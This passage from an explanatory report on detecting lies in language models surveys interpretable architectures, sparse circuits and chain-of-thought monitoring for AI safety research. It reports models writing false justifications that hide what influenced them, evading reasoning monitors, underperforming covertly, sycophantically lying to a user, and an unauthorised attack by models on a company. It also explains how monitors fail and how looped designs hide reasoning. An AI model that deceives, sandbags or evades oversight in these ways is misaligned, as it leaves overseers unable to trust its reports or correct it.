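Madsen and colleagues report benchmarks and steering tests for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and control over the subject of a text, but none for honesty. A model could therefore do well on all of them and still falsely tell the teacher that Sydney is Australia's capital.

The list of concepts may include deception as a subject, since texts about fraud and propaganda are common, but whether a model is writing about deception is separate from whether it is lying. The annotator sees only the passage it labels, so it can't tell whether someone who wrote "the capital of Australia is Sydney" was lying or mistaken. Even if one of the eight alignment-relevant labels were "dishonesty", the annotations could teach the model to recognise writing that sounds dishonest, but not to recognise when it disbelieves its own statement.

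The training method adds to this difficulty. The concept loss applies at the hidden words the model is trying to fill in, so the concepts mostly come to describe the upcoming text. If Steerling were about to write a confident falsehood about Sydney, the natural labels would be "Australian cities" and perhaps a confident tone, but they might not include the reason the model produced the falsehood.

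That reason may also no longer be represented by the time the model computes the concepts. The bottleneck comes after all the ordinary layers of the network, which can compute that the capital is Canberra, what the teacher wants and which answer to give without using any named variable. The last layer needs only enough information to produce the next word, so a belief that the model holds but does not express could be absent from both the concepts and the residual.

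The chatbot that Sun and colleagues built has four concept variables. Two register whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot recognised harmful requests 99.96% of the time, and setting the reply variables produced the intended kind of reply in 91% of cases. The reply variables describe the model's behaviour rather than the subject of a text, so a developer could try to add one for lying. But that would require labelled examples of lies, and the variable could fail in the same ways as a lie detector trained on them.

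Steerling could still help an auditor who had examples of lies. Researchers could train a copy to agree with users' false claims about facts it knows, then look for concepts that become active when it does. They could calculate how much such a concept, named or unnamed, contributes to the answer "Sydney", then switch the concept off and check whether the copy returns to "Canberra". This would show whether the concept influences the lie, which a probe alone cannot do.

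Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble an answer, which might help with the mistaken model. If it found articles that call Sydney the capital, they would suggest where the error came from. Madsen and colleagues warn that the search finds similar texts, not the ones that caused the answer. The search might return the same articles for the pressured model's answer of "Sydney."

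## Sparse and modular networks

In Steerling-8B, the concept layer comes after all the ordinary layers, so the steps that lead from "Canberra" to "Sydney" stay hidden. Developers of other designs try to make those steps easier to follow by limiting how many connections a network can use, or how many of its parts can be active at once. After training, they work out what each part has learned to do, rather than choosing concepts in advance.

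### Why one neuron has many jobs

A neuron in a language model multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs a single number. In ordinary models, the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more things than it has neurons, so each one is a pattern across several neurons.

Two internal numbers, for example, are enough to represent three subjects:

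| Subject of the text | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a subject, a later part of the network multiplies the two current numbers by that subject's row and adds the results. If the text is about French, the check for French gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can ignore because it is negative. If the text is about both French and football, those two checks each give only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as the subjects rarely appear together. But the first number changes for all three subjects, so someone watching it can't tell what it stands for.

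Spreading a concept across several neurons takes more connections than giving it its own neuron. If "football" is spread across two neurons, the network needs two weights to activate both, and two more for each later check for the concept. When training allows only a few nonzero weights, the network performs better if it gives a concept its own neuron. Developers can also widen the network without allowing more nonzero weights, which leaves room for more neurons that each represent one concept.

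### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models ended up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

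They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

For each task, the team looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that can do the task without the rest of the network. They found it by pruning. Every node, such as a neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass numbers to each other, gets a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value on ordinary code, so it no longer carries information about the current input. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to reduce

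L = L_task + c × (number of nodes left on)

Here c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Because each switch is either on or off, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the team substituted a smooth curve when calculating updates. They compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15) for the correct continuation.

### Closing a quotation

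The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In its first step, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active for both single and double marks, so it detects that a mark is present. The other has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one.

The second step uses an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each earlier position supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. The head weights each value in proportion to e^(query × key), and the weights sum to one. In this circuit, the neuron that registers a mark supplies the key, the neuron that registers its type supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant.

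Suppose the query is 1, the key is 4 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other positions, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85%. The head outputs about 0.85 after a double mark and −0.85 after a single one, and the sign determines which mark the model uses to close the quotation.

When the team froze everything outside a circuit, the model could still do the task. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged its performance. The team also pruned an ordinary dense model that predicted code as well as the sparse one. Averaged over the tasks, the dense model's circuits were about 16 times larger than the sparse model's at the same task loss.

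### A circuit that predicts mistakes

A small circuit could still misrepresent the model. The team's best evidence that its circuits are accurate comes from a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One node detects opening brackets. An attention head averages that signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

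Averaging over positions is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the average also depends on the list's length. A nested list with two opening brackets in eight positions has an average of 0.25, while a flat list of the same length has one opening bracket and an average of 0.125, so a threshold between the two values separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 positions, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

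As predicted, the full, unpruned model made this mistake on long lists. The team also predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and they did. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These tests are more convincing than the circuit's size because they use inputs that were not used to find it.

### Circuits that pruning makes up

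Few circuits have passed a test like that, and pruning can produce plausible circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI work with models trained on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model must predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, at a point where the sentence needs "he" or "she". The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronouns. A commenter on the post suggests that with so many nodes to switch off, a search can find a set whose effects cancel out in the way the task requires.

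In another test, the model had to finish sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right word is "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit could do well on these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The original model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have been using the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits did use it and got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

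Someone looking for a circuit for lying would face the same danger. If every lie in the examples came with an order to lie, pruning might return a circuit that detects the order, as many probes seem to have learned to do. Pruning might also return a circuit even if the model never lied.

Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also fixed deleted nodes at zero, whereas the OpenAI team fixed them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have been much larger, with about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

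### What sparsity costs, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues expect that better software could narrow the gap but that no hardware could close it.

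They also could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as the limit. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the work, calls having to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. He does not present the work mainly as a way to build models.

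The team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with bridges, which translate the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixed models, with early layers from one network and later layers from the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model. This pushes the sparse model to perform the same computations as the dense model at the same stage.

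To test a bridge, the researchers took a program with an opening double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to represent a single mark. When they applied this change to the dense model through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon. So the sparse model represented something that the dense model also uses, at least on these two small tasks and in a dense model with four layers. A bridge could still miss other computations in the dense model.

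A cheaper method needs no sparse model at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a block of a dense model's weights, W, with the product of two blocks that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it off and trace its effects. The method worked on one block of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and on all 48 blocks of the much smaller GPT-2. But this is post-hoc interpretability, since the dense model's training did not encourage it to organize its computation into these units. People still have to find out what each unit means.

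Dense models may also be less tangled than the theory of superposition implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons describe a computation as sparsely as features extracted with a separately trained tool. If so, dense models may offer some of the benefit of sparse training without its drawbacks.

### Explaining a single weight

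A circuit explains how a network does one task, but a weight in the circuit may also affect other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short rule can describe when a weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules describing those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

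Each rule was scored by measuring the model's loss twice, once with the weight kept only where the rule applies and once with it kept only where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only in the other places gives a loss of 2.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which are both 0.9 here. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text.

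The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. To count in the last column, a weight had to pass reliably on average across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

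Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share a design and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match its results table.) But testing weights one at a time puts dense models at a disadvantage, since each of their weights has little effect alone. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. About three-quarters of the weights with the largest effects also had none.

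The rules are also very simple. They rarely depend on words more than two or three positions away, and none uses information tracked across a text. Some weights may have failed only because this kind of rule cannot describe meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they are far too simple to express a condition like "the model is contradicting something it worked out earlier."

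### Fewer active neurons, single-purpose experts and word senses

Weight sparsity is one of several ways to make a computation easier to trace. In a survey that appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Yutong Gao and colleagues group readable designs by what makes them readable. Concept bottlenecks use named concepts, and some older models add up simple functions. The other designs limit a network's connections or activity, divide it into modules, or separate its internal representations into independent parts.

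*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model, trained on children's stories, that has 8,192 neurons in each layer but lets only eight be active at a time. A language model given a description of a neuron correctly predicted which new passages would activate it 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

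They also traced single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in "eat". When they forced a neuron associated with hunger strongly in the opposite direction, "eat" became much less likely. Across 15 more examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are easier to find than OpenAI's because each explains one word in one sentence rather than a whole task. The researchers also set all the other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning may apply here too.

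Modular designs divide a network into experts, smaller networks that each handle part of the input, and a router picks a few experts for each word. Many large models already work this way to save computing power, but their developers train the router to spread work evenly, and each expert still serves a mix of purposes, as ordinary neurons do. MONET uses hundreds of thousands of experts, with the aim of giving each a single role. Storing so many separately would take too much memory, so MONET assembles each expert from two parts. With 500 first parts and 500 second parts, for example, a model stores 1,000 parts and can form 250,000 experts. An auditor could then see which experts contributed to an answer. But the survey warns that routers with so many choices may leave many experts almost unused, and someone still has to check what each expert does.

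Backpack models separate the meanings of words. Each word in the vocabulary has a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each sense. "Capital" might have one for cities and another for money. The model's output is a weighted sum of the senses of the words in the text:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a sense vector and αᵢ(x) is its nonnegative weight in the text x. Since this is a plain sum, anyone can calculate how much each sense adds to the score of "Sydney", and editing a sense changes its contribution wherever the word appears.

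This could help distinguish the two models that answer the teacher with "Sydney". In the mistaken model, the support for "Sydney" might come from the senses of "capital" and "Australia". In the pressured model, those senses might support "Canberra" while the teacher's mention of Sydney outweighs them. But the teacher's mention gets its large weight from α, which the network calculates from the whole text, and the design doesn't make that calculation readable. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may be too simple where meanings interact.

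Their survey also warns that a sparse structure doesn't guarantee a clear meaning, and that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

### From brackets to lies

The OpenAI team explained three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, and chose tasks that looked simple.

| Task | How the model does it | Connections attached to the parts | How sure the team is |
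|---|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | Finds the opening mark and copies its type | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
| Close a list | Averages the opening brackets and applies a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 on parts left out of the explanation | Reasonably confident |
| Remember whether a variable is text or a set | Attaches the variable's name to its definition, then looks it up by name | 100 | Has a partial explanation |

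By number of connections, closing a list is the largest behaviour so far explained this way.

Even so, this example shows how a readable circuit could help lie detection by distinguishing errors that look the same in the output. When the model wrongly closes a long nested list with one bracket, the trace shows that its internal measure of depth had already fallen. The answer matches the internal measure, and both are wrong, as with the mistaken model. If the measure had stayed high while some other part of the network forced the single bracket, the case would resemble the pressured model's.

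The measure of depth is much simpler than a belief. To recognise that the pressured model is lying, researchers would have to find where it represents that Canberra is the capital, show that the same representation guides its travel plans, and trace how the teacher's hopes override it. The models in these experiments write only Python or simple stories and have no user to deceive. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the OpenAI team's work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and a couple of attention channels.

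Gao and colleagues mention deception only as a future target. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts about one important behaviour, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does. Researchers would need texts in which the dense model is known to deceive, and its way of deceiving would have to be simple enough to describe. The team concedes that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

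## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Researchers can't yet trace a belief through a network's connections, but most leading models already write out part of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. The best detector of trained lies relied on this chain of thought to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Models write it because of how developers build and train them, so changes to their design or training could eliminate it.

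### Why long reasoning passes through words

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which compute each new word in one pass from the first layer to the last. Each layer can use only what earlier layers worked out, at this word or any previous one. To carry a late layer's result back to the first layer, the model has to write a word, which it then reads on its next pass.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the text the model writes. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model needs at least ten passes and has to write at least nine words between them. It will usually need many more words, because a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information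 (log₂ 100,000).

People can usually follow this writing, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. A model could give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text.

The architecture also doesn't determine which reasoning steps appear in the text, so a model could write down the harmless ones and do the incriminating ones within a single pass. And the argument covers only tasks that are too long for one pass. The pressured model can probably recall Canberra, infer what the teacher hopes to hear and answer "Sydney" without writing anything first. If its reasoning does mention Canberra, that is only a habit that training can change. Secretly sabotaging a project over several weeks would probably take written planning. The guarantee is therefore stronger for the lies that most worry safety researchers than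 for everyday ones, although Korbak and colleagues warn that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning once people trust models with high-stakes work.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A monitor instead needs enough text to expose misbehaviour. If the pressured model wrote only "he wants to hear Sydney", it would leave out most of its computation but still expose the misbehaviour. The model could also look for an argument only because of the teacher's hopes, then reach its answer by reasoning that Sydney must be the capital because it is the largest city. If it wrote down only that reasoning, the text would be faithful in one sense but useless to a monitor.

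The best-known test of faithfulness slips a hint about the answer into a question. Anthropic researchers ran it in April 2025 and looked at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

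It may be too strong to say that a model hides a hint's influence when its written steps don't mention the hint. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence those steps even if the text never names it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful under the hint test were faithful by other measures they applied. This supports treating the text as part of the computation, but someone reading it to find out why the model chose its answer still wouldn't see the hint.

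AISI tested whether reading a model's written reasoning helps a monitor detect violations. In a simulated security task, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led the monitor to accept suspicious actions. AISI also says that models from the same family may miss similar problems. It could not check this with another company's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the drop in detection.

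By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A developer could also run separate monitors on the actions and the reasoning, and flag a record if either monitor flags it. The pair would catch every violation that the action monitor would catch alone, but it would raise more false alarms.

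An easier way to track the quality of reasoning is to have a language model grade it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grading legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Developers could use these grades to notice when reasoning is becoming terse or garbled, but a false justification that is fluently written might score well on both.

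### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward only its final answer. Training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a good answer, with no extra reward for reasoning that looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues note that this is one reason models sometimes write things like "Let's hack" before they cheat.

Suppose a grader also reads the reasoning and subtracts 2 from the reward if it finds an intention to mislead. With invented rewards, the pressured model's options would be:

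| Reasoning | Answer | Reward for the answer | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra, but he wants Sydney | Sydney | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| It's Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sydney is the largest city, so it must be the capital | Sydney | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the first and third options get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the cover story. Adding the penalty gives the cover story the highest reward, as happened with undetected lies when a lie detector set the reward.

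OpenAI therefore avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. In practice, this means hiding the chain of thought from anything that computes a reward, which is easy to get wrong in a large training system. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of models it had already released. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, a repost of the company's announcement, says that the amount was limited and that OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with the analysis. This is reassuring about small amounts of accidental grading, but larger amounts could still do harm.

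Training can put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning even when graders don't see it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can change the reasoning too. If developers use the chain of thought to find and fix faulty training tasks, then over many training runs they may end up selecting for models whose reasoning reveals fewer faults. Showing the reasoning to users would let more people spot problems, but it would also give the company a commercial reason to make the reasoning look good.

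Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that correcting a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer. A developer might then accept a small loss of readability, so they do not want an absolute ban on grading reasoning. But cleaner reasoning could mean either that the model is safer or that it is better at hiding unsafe reasoning, and a developer would need evidence from outside the text to tell which.

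### How much control a model has

A model might also hide its reasoning without any such training, if it could choose what to write while thinking about something else. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that test whether models can do this. Each task pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question.

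The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, but followed instructions about their final answers 38 to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 flagged its own use of a forbidden word and then used the word four more times. Press accounts disagree about the best score for controlling reasoning, which The Decoder gives as 36.1% and Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives as about 15.4%. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten, which suggested that more training of this kind would not make reasoning easier to disguise.

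GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, broke that pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 word fragments, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow an instruction about style may still be unable to evade a monitor. Inc. Russia, in an account of OpenAI's research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reports that in some tests models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

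### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. The company tested monitors that were given only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It scored each monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it caught by the share of innocent cases it passed. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and passes 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72, and one that flags nothing scores 0.

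Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than Sol's, even when nobody asked Astra to hide anything, mainly because Astra wrote less. The gap mostly closed at longer reasoning lengths, though in a few tests Astra's text remained less faithful or harder to follow. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was only because Astra was worse at concealing what it had done. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra.

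AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the estimate is roughly right, many more tasks can now be done in a single pass, and the argument that reasoning must appear in text no longer applies to them.

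OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and hide it. Astra was much more likely than Sol to evade monitors that read only a model's reasoning, and in one test it revealed less as soon as it learned that such a monitor existed. Specialised monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all of its attempts at sabotage. These monitors are less useful when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

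The results were better for tasks that Astra could not do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI asked it to solve hard maths problems secretly while doing programming work, and a monitor looking for unrelated maths always noticed. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a harmful plan may need writing only for its harmless parts. For example, a revolutionary who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it to write down train times. OpenAI's test was easier for the monitor than a task whose written steps have an innocent use, because solving a maths problem leaves maths on the page and the monitor knew to look for it.

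OpenAI says that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that most of the evasion occurred in tests that called for it. The LessWrong essay replies that some of the evidence for Astra's good alignment comes from reading the same reasoning that has become less informative. Evidence from Astra's actions doesn't have this problem. According to thezvi's account of OpenAI's November safety report, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, though monitors that also see actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

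The cause matters because it determines whether a company can reverse the change. Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, attributed the drop at launch to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning. If he is right, other companies should expect the same drop as their models improve. The LessWrong essay argues that the drop is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain, and points out that reinforcement learning had previously reduced models' control over their reasoning. Inc. Russia says OpenAI's researchers also link lower transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. These are partly choices, so a company could change them.

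### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The architectural change in Astra is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Such a network sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*). If the 100-layer network from the earlier example ran 20 of its layers ten times, it could do 80 + 200, or 280, steps in one pass. The 1,000-step problem would then take four passes and at least three written words instead of nine. With enough loops, the network could solve it without writing any intermediate words. Other designs feed a hidden vector back into the network instead of a word. The vector carries far more information, but a reader can't understand it.

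The main argument for looping is that it saves computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped networks matched ordinary ones using 50 to 90% less. Less visible reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, but looping could still make the problem worse.

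As an example of what could be lost, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, cited the unauthorised attack by OpenAI models on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, with precise technical specifications.

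A developer relying on the chain of thought would have to show that such losses had not gone too far. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) based on the chain of thought would have to establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe within a single pass and that its reasoning remains monitorable. AISI's maths result makes the first condition harder to meet, though solving a competition problem is a long way from causing a catastrophe.

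The roadmap suggests training a second model to translate the reasoning if it were no longer readable. This has the same problem as the guarded diamond, because people who can't read the vectors can't grade the translation. Researchers could test the translation by changing a vector and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts, but they would have to do this for the kinds of reasoning they most want to monitor.

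Another option is to use a smaller model that writes out longer reasoning. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company serving millions of requests would face higher costs and slower answers.

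## Whether design can replace the measuring of beliefs

A developer who could train a model never to deceive anyone, or could read its reasons directly, might not need a lie detector. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) raise this possibility in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a paper on how to measure what a model believes. They support both kinds of design and accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internals, for example if it reports its own uncertainty reliably. But they think belief measurement still has a central role because developers are rapidly producing models that are neither honest nor readable by design.

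### The case for doing without a detector

A detector can catch a lie only after the model has told it, while an honest model would have given the teacher the right answer. A detector also has to recognise new kinds of lies, and current detectors generalise badly. If training gave a model no reason to lie, nobody would have to predict which lies it might tell.

The case for readable models is just as strong for some questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and explains its choices. It could base a recommendation on a candidate's gender but cite her lack of experience. An auditor could train a probe to detect gender in the model's activations, but a model that has read the candidate's name probably represents her gender whether or not it affects the recommendation. If the model had to compute its recommendation from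 readable variables, the auditor could change the gender variable and see whether the recommendation changed. Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations added after training can't be relied on to show what affected a recommendation, because ordinary training never ties them to the computation.

The employer wants to know what causes the recommendation. The auditor can find that out without knowing what the model believes, so with a good enough design, no one would need to measure the model's beliefs in this case.

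### How anyone would know the training worked

Suppose a developer trains the pressured model until it answers "Canberra" to the teacher. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to be honest only in situations that look like the training. To find out which, someone has to compare what the model says with what it believes, and honesty training was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

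Behaviour can supply part of the comparison. If a developer runs n independent tests and finds no lies, the highest rate of lying p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that a model lies less than once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a single lie. A model that lies once in 10,000 answers and answers ten million questions a day would still tell 1,000 lies a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish the two, but OpenAI's models have become better at detecting tests.

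FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues for lie detection as a way to catch a model that becomes misaligned, deceives its evaluators and does harm after release. Testers could in principle catch such a model without a lie detector, but they would have to check every high-risk situation and make sure the model hadn't recognised the tests. Hidden abilities are easier to uncover. If a model is holding back on maths questions, for example, fine-tuning it on correct answers should make it start doing well. FAR.AI doubts that a similar method exists for hidden aims. The difficulty may be that developers don't know the correct answer to "what are you trying to achieve?", so they can't train the model on it.

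The best reply is that harm comes from what a model does, so a developer can test for harmful behaviour without measuring the model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues add that even an honest model could probably have a harmful goal that it isn't aware enough of to report. Its statements would match its beliefs, so neither honesty training nor a perfect lie detector would reveal the goal. This is a good reason to test behaviour whatever else a developer does. But such tests don't help with a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arrives.

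LawZero's argument for Scientist AI replaces the comparison with an account of how training works. According to LawZero, if no stage of training rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, a mismatch between its answers and the evidence could arise only by accident. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some areas. Herrmann and Levinstein are answering the claim that language models couldn't have beliefs because a model trained only to predict words can't be tracking the truth. But their point also limits arguments like LawZero's, because it implies that training for honest answers doesn't establish what goes on inside the network that gives them.

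Bengio and colleagues don't rely on the training goal alone, but their theorem concerns agreement with the evidence. Such agreement is enough for someone who wants a sound forecast, but it doesn't show what the network believes.

### A readable variable is not yet a belief

A readable architecture could supply the comparison directly if one of its variables represented the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for such a representation, all of them matters of degree.

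Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about questions whose answers the model should know. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them must be true. But accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties, such as being easy to check online, coincide with truth in any set of settled facts. For example, the probes that misclassified negations were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were included.

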